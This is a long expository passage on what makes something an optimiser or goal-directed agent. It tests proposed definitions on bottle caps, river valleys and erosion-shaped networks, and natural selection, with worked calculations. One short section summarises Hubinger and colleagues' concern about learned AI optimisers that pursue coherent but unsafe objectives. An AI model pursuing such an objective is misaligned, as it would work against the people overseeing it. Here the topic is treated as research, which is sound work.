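One comment under *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* compares an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that is determined to stay on its bottle and has arms and manufacturing equipment. Both caps stay on in calm conditions, but only the superintelligent one would stay on if a person tried hard to remove it. The comment suggests that a real optimiser succeeds in a much larger set of circumstances, including hostile ones.

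Another commenter asked how to count or weight the circumstances, and pointed out that boulders do better than people at many tasks. For example, a boulder would stay in place through far more of a thousand storms than a person would. A better count would include only circumstances that call for different responses. A fixed cap cannot both stay tight to keep still water in and loosen to save a fermenting drink. The superintelligent cap could do both, but counting this way turns the test into a version of the adaptation test.

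Another suggestion in the comments on *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* is to define an optimiser by its sensory, motor and processing parts. This definition excludes the cap and the rock, but it probably includes the thermostat with its boiler, and perhaps the liver, which responds to substances in the blood by releasing others.

#### Downstream of an optimiser

Someone else proposed keeping the definition Filan criticised but drawing a weaker conclusion from it. If an objective is met much better because a system exists, we should conclude only that the system is downstream of an optimiser for that objective. This fits the bottle cap, whose designer wanted water to stay in bottles.

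Filan agreed that this was important but found cases where it fails. There would be no Holiday Inns without the Earth's crust, so the crust would be downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns. Similarly, his liver would be downstream of an optimiser for his income. The proposer then added that the optimiser must have caused the system, which excludes the crust because it is much older than any hotel company. Even with this addition, the definition can only recognise things that optimisers have made, so it relies on some other account of what an optimiser is.

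Yudkowsky had already allowed for such objects in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he says we can call a Toyota Corolla an "optimized" object because it helps people get what they want, even if they don't care about it for its own sake.

#### Searching inside

Filan suspected that a good definition would have to look at a system's internal workings. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) propose one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They use the bottle cap to show that behaviour isn't enough. The cap's designer searched through possible tools for holding water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search, so in their terms it has a purpose but no goal.

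They also raise the familiar problem of an objective that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does. A bottle cap perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but knowing this is neither interesting nor useful.

The definition classifies all of this section's cases as Filan would want. Bottle caps, rocks and livers aren't optimisers because they don't search through options. The go player searches through options whoever is watching, and the buggy chess program is still an optimiser even if an observer can predict its blunders.

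But internal search can also have no effect. Imagine a cap with a chip inside that compares thousands of plans for keeping the water in but can't carry out any of them. By this definition it is an optimiser, although it keeps the water in no better than an ordinary cap. Other systems behave as if they were searching but aren't. Suppose a second go player once worked out a good reply to every position that will come up, and now recites the replies from memory. The two players make the same moves, but only the one who is still thinking counts as an optimiser. The distinction has some basis, because only the thinker would play differently if the rules changed.

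Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Search is also much easier to rule out in a bottle cap than in a trained neural network. MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might reveal which variables its goal concerns and identify goals that stay the same when circumstances change. But in 2024 they considered that research to be in its infancy and found measuring behaviour more practical for the time being.

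## Rivers and other landscapes that funnel outcomes

A bottle cap only keeps water where it already is, while a valley, though just as inert, brings water from all its slopes to the same stream. Rivers involve two such processes. Over a few hours, water runs down a valley whose shape hardly changes. Over thousands of years, the water erodes the ground and reshapes the valley. The tests have to be applied to each process separately, because the thing that might be pursuing a goal is the water in the first and the whole landscape in the second.

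### A ball in a valley

Flint's model of the faster process is a ball rolling in a small valley. *The ground of optimization* classifies the ball and valley together as an optimising system, because the ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, even if someone pushes it on the way. The system is robust to few other changes. If the ball were a cube, for example, it would not roll down.

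Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The basin and the target stay the same, but if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it. He therefore regards the ball alone as a weak case of optimisation and the ball with the robot as a stronger one, with a continuous range of systems in between.

The robot also makes the system easier to break, as Flint points out. Flipping a single bit in its memory might disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Other small changes would give the robot a new goal. If someone reversed a sign in its code, it might carry the ball to the highest point instead, still getting over barriers on the way. No similarly small change to a valley would make the ball roll to the top.

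When a raindrop falls on a watershed, a gust of wind can decide which of two seas it reaches. The gust moves the drop from one basin of attraction into another but doesn't change where water on either side flows, so the raindrop isn't an exception to the way landscapes funnel outcomes.

A valley's optimisation power depends on the default. Suppose that without the valley, a drop would be equally likely to end up on any of 1,024 patches of ground, and with the valley it ends up on the lowest. The valley then scores 10 bits. If the default includes the valley, the drop would have ended up there anyway and the score is zero. Removing a valley is less clearly defined than removing a bottle cap, because some other landscape has to take its place, and the score depends on whether that landscape is a plain, a hill or another valley.

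### A hollow on the way to the sea

People often describe rivers as making their way to the sea. An invented slope shows what is wrong with this description. It has six cells, with heights 9, 7, 5, 6, 3 and 0, and the last cell is the sea. A drop that lands on the summit runs from 9 to 7 and from 7 to 5, and there it stops, because the next cell is higher. (A heavy ball might have enough speed to roll over the 6, but a trickle of water loses its speed to friction.)

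The rule "move to a lower neighbouring cell if there is one" predicts all of this, whereas the goal "reach the sea" predicts that the drop will climb to 6 and keep going.

Suppose an observer watches the drop for ten steps. It moves towards the sea in the first two and stays in the hollow for the other eight. At each step it could have moved seaward, moved inland or stayed. If the observer considers only this rule and this goal, and averages over error rates as Orseau and colleagues do, this sequence has a probability of 1 in 11 under the rule and 1 in 126,720 under the goal. P(agent) is then about 0.009%.

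However, the result depends on which goals are on the list. The goal "be as low as possible after the next step" makes the same predictions as the rule. If the observer adds it and gives the two goals equal weight, P(agent) rises to about 33%. As with the thermostat, no further observation could distinguish this goal from the rule.

Once enough rain has collected to raise the water in the hollow from 5 to 6, the next drop spills over the rim and runs down to the sea. The downhill rule still explains every step, provided it applies to the surface of the water and not to the ground beneath. Someone who saw only where the drop started and finished might think it had found a way round an obstacle.

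The two explanations again predict different outcomes if the hollow has another rim, at a height of 5.5, that leads to a closed pit. Water seeking the sea would wait for the pool to reach 6, but real water flows over the lower rim and collects in the pit. The Jordan similarly runs into the Dead Sea, which has no outlet.

The score designed by MacDermott and colleagues doesn't compare goals with rules, so the water does better on it. Suppose drops start equally often at each of the five cells above the sea, and at each step a drop either moves one cell seaward or stays. Drops at 9, 7, 6 and 3 move seaward and drops at 5 stay. For the goal of getting one cell nearer to the sea, they score 0.19 nats, the same as the mouse that goes to the cheese four times out of five. For the goal of being as low as possible after the next step, they score 0.69 nats, the maximum.

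Water fails the adaptation test. Suppose we leave the slope below the summit unchanged and put a sea on the far side, so that the heights are now 0, 8, 9, 7, 5, 6 and so on. A drop on the summit would reach the nearer sea by way of the 8, but it still runs down the steeper side, to the 7 and then into the hollow at 5. Every later drop does the same.

Changes downstream can affect water upstream, but only by altering the slope there. If someone dams the hollow with a wall 8 units high, the pool eventually covers the cell at 7 as well, and water arriving from the summit slows down sooner. The water still follows the same rule, but the surface is now flat where it used to slope.

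A canal taken together with its engineers would pass the test, as a bottle cap does when taken together with its makers. But a natural valley has no designers, and is more like the rock that happens to fit the pipe.

### Romeo and the iron filings

The hollow resembles an older example in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which compares Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. If nothing is in the way, both move straight towards what attracts them. If a card covers the magnet, the filings keep pressing against the card, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to her. Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path to it, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

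James makes the same point with air bubbles and a frog, both trapped under an upside-down jar of water. The bubbles stay at the top of the jar. The frog, which needs air, swims down and away from the air until it finds the rim.

A drop in the hollow is like the bubbles. The pool that fills the hollow and spills over is a little more like Romeo, but it gets over the rim only because more water arrives, whereas Romeo can get past an obstacle on his own. If the rain stops, the pool stays where it is until it evaporates or soaks away.

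In the twentieth century, Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for marks of directed behaviour that didn't depend on minds. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, adopts two of these. Persistence is a tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is a tendency to find that course from different starting points. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship has both, since it can start from many places and corrects itself if a current pushes it aside. These marks are very close to Flint's definition, with its wide basin and tolerance of disturbances, and they meet the same difficulty, because a ball in a bowl also has both.

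#### Keeping the ball out

Nagel himself raised the ball as a problem for his account. Babcock (2023) explains in *Teleology and function in non-living nature* that Nagel dealt with it by requiring a directed system to have parts that can act independently of one another. One of a torpedo's jets can fire without the others, and the torpedo reaches the ship because they fire in a suitable combination. A ball has no such parts, and neither does water on a slope. A heating system probably does, since someone could wire its thermostat and boiler together the other way round.

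The biologist Ernst Mayr drew a different distinction. He called a process "teleonomic" if an internal program regulates it, as he thought DNA regulates an organism's growth, and "teleomatic" if it reaches an end only through the laws of nature. His example of a teleomatic process was a rock falling down a well. Water running to the sea is clearly teleomatic too.

Babcock thinks both attempts fail. He draws on Nagel's concession that people before Newton might well have counted a pendulum as goal-directed. That would mean the pendulum lost its goal when physicists learned to explain it. Babcock also imagines that someone discovers a law that predicts a food-seeking bacterium's movements almost perfectly. The bacterium would seem less mysterious, but it would behave exactly as before, so it is hard to see why it should have stopped seeking food.

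This is an objection to any definition that depends on what an observer finds surprising. It is a weaker objection to the requirement for independent parts, because a torpedo still has its separate jets after an engineer has explained them.

#### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea (2021) accept the ball instead of excluding it. In *An externalist teleology*, they argue that guidance always comes from a larger structure, which they call a field, that surrounds the thing it guides. The torpedo's field is the sound spreading from the ship. A sunflower's field is sunlight, and young sunflowers stop turning from east to west in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp. The insides of the torpedo and the plant are necessary for the movement, but they don't contain the information about which way to turn.

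The fields in Babcock and McShea's account of goal-directedness can also be solid. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023) gives the example of a lake whose sloping bank directs rain back into the water from wherever it lands. A river valley does the same, so on their account the water in it is goal-directed, though only to a very small degree. The degree depends on persistence and plasticity. A falling rock is barely goal-directed, a ball circling a bowl is slightly more so because it can briefly move away from the bottom, and a torpedo or an organism is much more so.

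An obvious objection is that almost anything can be a field. In one of Babcock and McShea's examples, caribou migrate away from a population of mosquitoes that weighs about 96 million pounds in total, and the mosquitoes are the field. Babcock and McShea reply that "field" is no more permissive than "mechanism", which scientists use freely. They also say they are describing a regularity among goal-directed things, not giving necessary and sufficient conditions. That is a fair defence of the word, but it means finding a field around a river does little to show that the river has a goal.

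Babcock and McShea's own example of sea turtles suggests a more serious difficulty. A turtle uses the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where it hatched, so two turtles from different beaches can meet at the same point in the field and swim off in different directions. Both can use the field to locate themselves, but which beach each one heads for depends on something it brought with it. Two drops of water at the same point on a slope go the same way, whatever their history. This contrast seems a better place to draw a line than the presence of a field, but it relies on the internal differences that Babcock and McShea wanted to do without.

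Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, propose a narrower account, in which goals are temporary attractors that form in an organism's patterns of sensing and moving. An attractor counts as a goal only if it helps to maintain the organism. One advantage of this account is that it allows for mistakes. Unlike a drop that ends up in the hollow, an animal that walks into a trap has made a mistake, judged by the standard of its own survival.

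### Boring attractors

Most definitions of optimisation count any system that moves towards an attractor, including a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. *Defining optimization* lists this among its hard cases as "attractors as boring optimization". People became interested in optimisation because it seemed unusual or impressive, and a rolling ball is neither, so these definitions may miss what people wanted them to capture. The page still counts attractors as optimisers and uses "agents" for the more interesting kind.

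This is consistent, and it keeps the definition of optimisation simple by leaving the harder problem to the definition of an agent. But because a puddle also optimises in this sense, someone worried about a dangerous machine would learn little from hearing that it optimises.

The alternative would be to require that optimisation be surprising, but then the answer would depend on what the observer knows, which is also Nagel's problem with the pendulum. A traveller without a map might be surprised that streams from a hundred hills arrive at one town, even though its residents would expect it. Flint's measure of robustness is more promising because it doesn't depend on the observer's knowledge.

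The page also raises the difficulty that some systems wander through all their possible states if they run for long enough, so they can optimise only for a while. This applies to rivers, because water that reaches the sea evaporates and some of it falls on the hills again. "Water ends up in the sea" therefore describes a single journey, not what happens to the water over many years.

### Networks that save energy

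Over thousands of years, streams shift, join and capture one another's water. River networks worldwide look much alike despite differences in rock, vegetation and climate, and hydrologists have explained this by supposing that the networks dissipate little energy. *Energy Dissipation, Runoff Production, and the Three-Dimensional Structure of River Basins* (Rodríguez-Iturbe, Rinaldo and colleagues, 1992) starts from three principles: each link of a network dissipates as little energy as possible, dissipation per unit area of channel is the same everywhere, and total dissipation across the network is as small as possible.

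Here is how the total works. Water loses energy as it runs downhill, and the loss at any point is proportional to the flow multiplied by the drop in height. The flow is roughly proportional to A, the area that drains through that point. Larger streams have gentler slopes: the slope is roughly proportional to A^(γ−1), with γ close to 1/2 in real basins, so a stream that drains four times the area is about half as steep. As *Generation and application of river network analogues* sets out, multiplying the flow by the drop gives a loss proportional to A^γ. The total is then

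H = sum over all points of A^γ

When the exponent γ is 1/2, streams lose less energy by sharing a channel. Two separate streams that each drain 100 cells of a grid lose 10 units of energy apiece at every cell they cross, or 20 in total. If they join, the single stream loses √200, or about 14. According to *Variational Analysis of Landscape Elevation and Drainage Networks* (2019), exponents between 0 and 1 produce branching trees like those of real rivers. An exponent above 1 makes water take the shortest path to the edge, and one below 0 favours loops.

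An optimal channel network is a network without loops that a computer finds by lowering H. In the simplest method, the computer redirects one link at random, keeps the change if H falls, and repeats this until it finds almost no more improvements. This greedy search stops at a local minimum, a network that no single redirection would improve. Another method, annealing, at first accepts many changes that raise H, then gradually accepts fewer, which lets it escape from local minima and approach the network with the lowest H.

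#### The better search fits worse

In *Evolution and selection of river networks*, Rinaldo, Rigon and colleagues compare their results with real rivers by looking at how often large streams occur. The share of points that drain an area of at least *a* falls roughly in proportion to *a*^−β. In real basins, β is 0.43 ± 0.02. Networks from the greedy search match this, while quick annealing under tight constraints gives 0.48 and the best possible network has 0.50. So among points that drain at least 100 cells, about 14% drain at least 10,000 in a real basin, compared with 10% in the best network.

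Rivers therefore look more like the result of a short-sighted search than a thorough one. *An Analytical and Numerical Study of Optimal Channel Networks* reaches the same conclusion, suggesting that real rivers soon get trapped in a local minimum. Like the drop in the hollow, the network as a whole has stopped where every small step leads upwards, although there is lower ground elsewhere. Annealing, like James's frog, can move away from the target for a while.

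The match between low-energy networks and real rivers shows that energy matters. Earlier models, which treated all tree-shaped networks as equally likely, also seemed to fit real rivers. Rinaldo and colleagues attribute this apparent fit to the tests, which used branching statistics that any network without loops must have. Of the two kinds of network, only the low-energy ones passed stricter comparisons of areas and lengths.

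A square of four cells, with the outlet in one corner, shows how a network can get stuck. In a branched network, both of the outlet's neighbours drain into it, and the far corner drains through one of them. The cells drain areas of 4, 2, 1 and 1, so H is 2 + 1.41 + 1 + 1, or 5.41. If the water instead flows round the square in a single chain, the areas are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and H is 6.15. Sending all the water from the top cell of the chain directly to the outlet would lower H by 0.73. But sending only 1% of that cell's water by the new route raises H to 6.23, because a tiny stream loses a lot of energy for the water it carries.

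The computer's greedy search would find this improvement because it moves whole links at a time, but a change that had to begin as a trickle would not get started. Rinaldo and colleagues show that every network without loops is a local minimum in this weaker sense, so the property does not distinguish one such network from another. *Local minimal energy landscapes in river networks* notes that in nature only exceptional events can radically change a river's course.

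The four-cell square has four possible networks, two branched and two in a chain. If all four are equally likely by default, settling on either of the branched ones counts as 1 bit of optimisation power.

Flint's definition gives different answers for different targets. A particular network of streams is a poor target, because land with a different original shape would have produced a different network. The class of low-energy networks is a better target. Similarly, the target for Flint's tree is full size, not a particular arrangement of branches.

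### Erosion without a plan

A river network can come to lose less energy without anything measuring that energy. *Cellular Models for River Networks* describes a simulation of erosion that makes no assumption about total energy loss. The loss still fell almost steadily, from 7,600 units to between 6,700 and 6,800, and then changed very little.

Rinaldo and colleagues explain why with an equation for the height of the land. Leaving out the slow smoothing of hillsides, it is

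rate of change in height = uplift − α × flow × slope²

where uplift is the rate at which movements of the Earth's crust raise the ground and α measures how easily it erodes. Every term refers to conditions at a single place. Yet if a network is a local minimum of H under the redirection of single links, the landscape built from it is steady under this equation, with erosion exactly balancing uplift. The reverse isn't true. Some steady landscapes are not local minima, so erosion can come to rest even where redirecting one stream would save energy.

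The equation also implies that a landscape does not hold its slopes or height constant. If uplift doubles, erosion must double to match it, which at the same flow requires slopes about 41% steeper. The hills grow about 41% higher and stay that way. The landscape is therefore less like a thermostat than like the heater fixed at half power, which lets the room settle at a new temperature whenever the weather changes.

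"Rivers minimise energy loss" is still a much better description than "rivers want to reach the sea". It covers basins of many sizes on many kinds of rock, which is the kind of unity Bennett asks of explanations by goals. But the erosion equation is about as short, and it also predicts how quickly a landscape changes and where it will get stuck. Hydrologists also have to choose which quantity the river is supposed to minimise. *Explaining the climate sensitivity of junction geometry in global river networks* makes defining the energy the first step of any energy-minimising model, and the exponent in H already comes from the slopes of real rivers.

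The adaptation test is harder to apply to a landscape than to running water, because the network of streams changes over thousands of years. The network determines the route water takes from where it falls to where it leaves the basin, so it could count as the river's policy, with erosion as the process that trains it. If the climate changed and most of the rain fell on the other side of the basin, erosion would gradually rearrange the streams, and the new arrangement would probably waste less energy under the new conditions than the old one would.

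Kenton and colleagues' check gives a way to decide whether a river network values low energy loss for its own sake. Suppose a brake at the outlet dissipated exactly as much energy as the network upstream had saved, so that the total loss was the same for every network. An engineer who had been redirecting streams to reduce that total would have no reason to continue. But erosion upstream would carry on as before, because it depends on local flow and slope, not on the total.

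## Natural selection

Natural selection, like erosion, reshapes things in many small steps. Organisms in a population differ, some of the differences affect how many offspring they have, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. So variants that reproduce more become more common. Over time, this process has produced eyes and wings, which look as if someone had designed them.

The possible agent here is natural selection itself, not the organisms in the population it acts on. A cheetah chasing a gazelle may well be an agent, but that doesn't settle whether the process that produced cheetahs is one.

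### Organisms and Mother Nature

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists use the language of goals. Type 1 thinking treats an evolved organism as the agent. In his review of the book, Wilson repeats Okasha's example of a cactus, whose goal is to survive and whose spines are its strategy against animals that would eat it. Type 2 thinking treats the evolutionary process as the agent, as when people say that Mother Nature picks the best traits and discards the rest.

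Okasha thinks type 1 works where an organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they all contributed to its own reproduction. Some flowering plants lack this unity. They grow the organs that make pollen, but genes in their mitochondria (structures inside the cell that have their own DNA) stop the pollen from forming. Mitochondria pass only down the female line, so pollen doesn't help those genes spread. It is hard to say whether such a plant is trying to make pollen. Wilson points out that we call people agents even though they also have conflicting aims, so a little disunity can't rule out agency. Okasha himself calls unity a matter of degree in Big Biology's interview *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*.

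Gardner (2019), an evolutionary biologist, defends type 1 on the grounds that researchers notice more patterns when they can think of organisms as agents than when they can only track gene frequencies. *Biological agency* argues against a stronger claim, that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain the agency of organisms, and finds no support for it in current biology.

Type 2 has fewer defenders. Okasha writes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that Darwinism rules out the idea that evolution itself is directed at a goal, though its products may be. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that type 2 probably does more harm than good, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it. However, Darwinism rules out only a plan laid down in advance, and none of the five tests requires one, so they still have to be applied to selection.

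The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give type 1 a mathematical foundation. His "formal Darwinism" looks for proofs that connect the equations for changing gene frequencies to a description of an individual choosing the best available strategy. One such connection is that if every organism is already doing the best it can, selection has nothing left to change. Okasha finds the project useful but objects that gene frequencies can cycle for ever even when selection acts alone, without any element of chance. According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to show case by case that a trait is an adaptation.

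### Bits against chance

An allele is a version of a gene, and it reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Suppose a new allele appears in one member of a population of 1,024, where each organism has one copy of the gene. If the allele does not affect reproduction, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching fixation, because each copy in the population is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later copies. Its rise from a frequency of 1/1,024 to fixation therefore counts as 10 bits of optimisation power.

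The default distribution, which was hard to specify for thermostats and valleys, is unusually clear for natural selection. Biologists have a detailed theory of neutral evolution, in which organisms still mutate, breed and die by chance but no variant has an advantage. An investigator can therefore remove selection and leave everything else in place.

However, one useless allele in 1,024 also reaches fixation by luck and scores the same 10 bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions instead of single outcomes. If ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) its probability without, the information due to selection is

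D = sum over outcomes of ψ(u) × log₂ (ψ(u) ÷ φ(u))

If selection makes fixation certain, D is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. If it only raises the chance of fixation from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 50, D is about 0.06 bits. An allele with no effect on fitness has a D of zero, even if it reaches fixation by chance. Unlike optimisation power, D doesn't require a ranking of outcomes. It measures how strongly selection steers a population, but not whether the outcome is good.

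#### Kimura's accounting

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had made a similar calculation decades earlier. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. He related the rate at which it accumulates to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better allele is still replacing a worse one. The formula in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (Kimura, 1960) is

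H = L ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 × L bits per generation

In the simplest model, taking an allele from frequency p to fixation requires a total load of −ln p, whether selection is fast or slow. For p = 1/1,024, the load is 6.93, and dividing by ln 2 gives 10 bits.

Kimura estimated the load at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation, or one such allele about every 34 generations. He put the total since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, at around 10⁸ bits, which is consistent with a generation of about a year. For comparison, a human genome of 3 billion base pairs could hold at most 6 billion bits.

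Hledík and colleagues prove a much looser limit. They measure the cost of selection, C, by how much relative fitness varies within the population, and show that the information gained per generation in a population of size N is at most N × C, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. For the same C, this allows up to N times as much information as the early limits.

Strong selection is wasteful because it controls how allele frequencies change along the way as well as where they end up. At the extreme, only carriers of the new allele reproduce, so it reaches fixation in one generation, at a cost of 10 bits for 10 bits of information. Weak selection leaves most of the path to chance and slightly shifts the odds of the final outcome, so it can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. On favourable assumptions, selection could accumulate 600 million bits in about a million human generations,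 roughly 2,000 times Kimura's rate. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed.

#### Holding on to what selection has gained

Copying errors steadily destroy information that selection has accumulated. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the error rate in mammals at about one per 100 million DNA bases per generation. If removing each harmful error takes one death, selection can protect only about 100 million bases. The post concludes that selection probably reached this limit long ago and has since replaced old complexity with new.

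A limit of this kind holds for organisms that don't exchange genes, but populations can avoid it through sex and weak selection. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each gene affecting fitness by about 1%. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits per gene, but this added up to 88 bits and took very little selection overall. How much a real genome can maintain is still an open question.

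Selection's optimisation scores are all positive, but none of them depends on whether the population returns after a disturbance, which Flint's definition requires.

### Three populations

Flint's test gives such different results for different populations that it has no single answer for natural selection as a whole. Three small models with invented numbers illustrate this, each giving a different result.

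#### A stable mixture

In the first, each organism has two copies of a gene, and each copy is either A or a. Fitness, the average number of offspring relative to the best type, is 0.9 for AA, 1 for Aa and 0.7 for aa. The textbook example of an advantage for Aa is the sickle-cell allele, which protects against malaria in one copy but causes a serious disease in two.

If A has frequency p and the organisms mate at random, then

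average fitness of A = 0.9p + (1 − p)
average fitness of a = p + 0.7(1 − p)

The two alleles have equal fitness when p is 0.75. If p starts at 0.5, A has a fitness of 0.95 and a has 0.85, so p rises to about 0.528 in the next generation. If p starts at 0.9, it falls. From any mixture of the two alleles, p ends up at 0.75, and it returns there if a disaster or migration shifts it. The population is an optimising system whose basin of attraction excludes p = 0 and p = 1, because a population that has lost one allele can't get it back without mutation or migration.

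Changing one genotype's fitness changes the target. If aa had a fitness of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the population would settle at 0.5 and return there from any mixture.

Mean fitness rises from 0.9 at p = 0.5 to its maximum of 0.925 at p = 0.75. If we record frequencies to the nearest percent and treat all 101 values as equally likely by default, reaching 0.75 scores 6.7 bits for raising fitness. The geneticist Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes popularized this picture of a population climbing a hill whose height is mean fitness.

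#### The worst state wins

The second population plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 offspring each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Organisms meet at random and their offspring copy them exactly, an arrangement that theorists call replicator dynamics. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, then

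cooperators average 3x
defectors average 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x
the whole population averages 1 + 3x − x²

Defectors always do better than cooperators, by 1 + x, so they take over from any starting point that includes some of them. The basin contains almost every starting point and the target is a single state, in which everyone defects, so this population passes Flint's test as easily as the first did.

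But the target is the state with the lowest mean fitness. Mean fitness is 3 when everybody cooperates, 2.25 when half do and 1 when nobody does. Every possible outcome is at least as good by this ranking as the one that occurs, so selection scores 0 bits for raising fitness. If we instead rank the states by how common defectors are, selection gets the maximum score for the same outcome. By the measure D, selection has also steered the population far from where chance would have left it.

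Grafen's connection between selection and individual choice still holds here. Once all the others defect, each organism is doing the best it can, because cooperating would leave it with no offspring. A biologist can therefore correctly predict what each organism does by type 1 thinking, which treats the organism as an agent that wants offspring. Type 2 thinking, which treats selection as an agent that wants organisms to have as many offspring as possible, would predict the population wrongly.

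#### Going in circles

In the third population, each of three types beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. When one type becomes common, the type that beats it starts to spread and soon becomes common enough for the third type to spread.

Side-blotched lizards seem to compete in this way. Males with orange throats take territory from males with blue throats. Yellow-throated males hold no territory and mate unnoticed in the orange males' territories, but blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males out. In a Californian population in the early 1990s, each colour in turn became the most common. The records cover only a few years, so the cycle might not last forever and could slowly die down to a steady mixture of colours.

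Whether a model population passes Flint's test depends on the payoffs. Suppose a win adds 1 to fitness, a loss subtracts 1 and a tie changes nothing. The product of the three frequencies then stays constant. An even mixture, with a product of 1/27 (about 0.037), stays as it is. A population that starts with 50%, 30% and 20% has a product of 0.03, so it can never reach the even mixture and goes round a closed loop. If something disturbs it, it moves to a different loop and doesn't return to the first, so it fails Flint's test for the same reason as a satellite nudged into a new orbit. Mean fitness stays the same throughout, and no outcome ranks above any other.

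If a win adds 2 and a loss still subtracts 1, the population spirals in to the even mixture and passes the test. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the population spirals outwards and fails the test. Changing only how much a win adds can therefore reverse the result, even with the same three types and the same rule about which beats which.

### What Fisher's theorem promises

The statistician Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection" seems to contradict the prisoner's dilemma. Fisher wrote that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Because variance is never negative, many readers thought he had proved that selection always makes populations fitter. Veit reports that Gardner uses the theorem to identify the individual organism as an agent that maximises its own fitness. Okasha replies that Gardner reads his own agenda into Fisher.

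Specialists now generally read the theorem as covering only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to changing gene frequencies, assuming each gene's effect on fitness stays fixed. They count everything else, including the effect of one type's spread on the others, as a change in the environment.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the rest can be. When half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the variance in fitness is 0.5625. The change in mean fitness has two parts:

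| Part of the change, per unit of time | Amount |
|---|---|
| Defectors become commoner, with each type's fitness held fixed | +0.5625 |
| Both types do worse because there are fewer cooperators to meet | −1.3125 |
| Total | −0.75 |

Fisher's theorem holds exactly for the first row but doesn't cover the second. It guarantees that selection pushes the population towards whatever reproduces best at that moment, but the population may not end up fitter.

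Mean fitness can fall even when no type's fitness depends on the other types. The statistician P. A. P. Moran showed this in 1964 for traits that depend on more than one gene, and concluded that adaptive landscapes don't exist in general. For example, suppose organisms have two genes, the combinations AB and ab have fitness 1, and the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. After one round of random mating, with the genes freely reshuffled, a quarter of the offspring are mismatched and the mean drops to 0.875.

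Every allele still has a frequency of one half. A landscape that gives each set of allele frequencies a single height can't represent the change, because the same point would need two heights. The reshuffling causes the drop and selection then works against it, but in any sexual species mating keeps rearranging the population that selection acts on. Hill-climbing therefore occurs only in some models, including the stable mixture above, and an investigator has to check for it each time.

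### What would selection be deciding?

The tests of behaviour can be applied only to a decision. In natural selection, the obvious candidate is which of two variants becomes more common in the next generation. The input would be the variants' rates of reproduction, and the policy would be "the variant that reproduces more becomes more common".

That rule makes predictions only if the observer works out fitness from something other than success in becoming more common, such as how well a moth's colour hides it from birds. Otherwise the rule could never be wrong and would predict nothing, which is the old complaint that "survival of the fittest" means survival of those who survive.

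MacDermott and colleagues' score again depends heavily on the choice of goal. Suppose the goal is to raise mean fitness in the next generation. The stable mixture moves the right way whenever it is away from 0.75, so it scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options. The prisoner's dilemma population also scores 0.69 because it moves the wrong way every time, like the mouse that always runs away from the cheese.

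The agent-versus-device test gives a clearer answer if the observer treats both populations as the work of a single process. With ten generations from each, the rule is right all twenty times, so averaging over error rates gives the record a probability of 1/21. The goal of raising mean fitness is right only ten times, which gives a probability of 1 in 3,879,876. If these are the only two candidates, P(agent) is about 0.0005%.

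A goal without foresight, "favour whatever reproduces most now", does better. It makes the same twenty predictions as the rule. If the observer adds this goal to the list and weights the two goals equally, P(agent) rises to about 33%, as it did for the drop of water, and more data wouldn't change that figure.

Natural selection does not act with foresight, so an account of it gains nothing by adding a goal that requires foresight. Suppose two mutations each reduce fitness by 10% alone but raise it by 20% together. A breeder who knew this would keep the first mutants alive until the second mutation appeared. Selection removes them, although in a small population chance sometimes preserves them for long enough. Like the drop in the hollow, the population tends to stay where it is, because its fitness would have to fall before it could rise.

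### A change of climate

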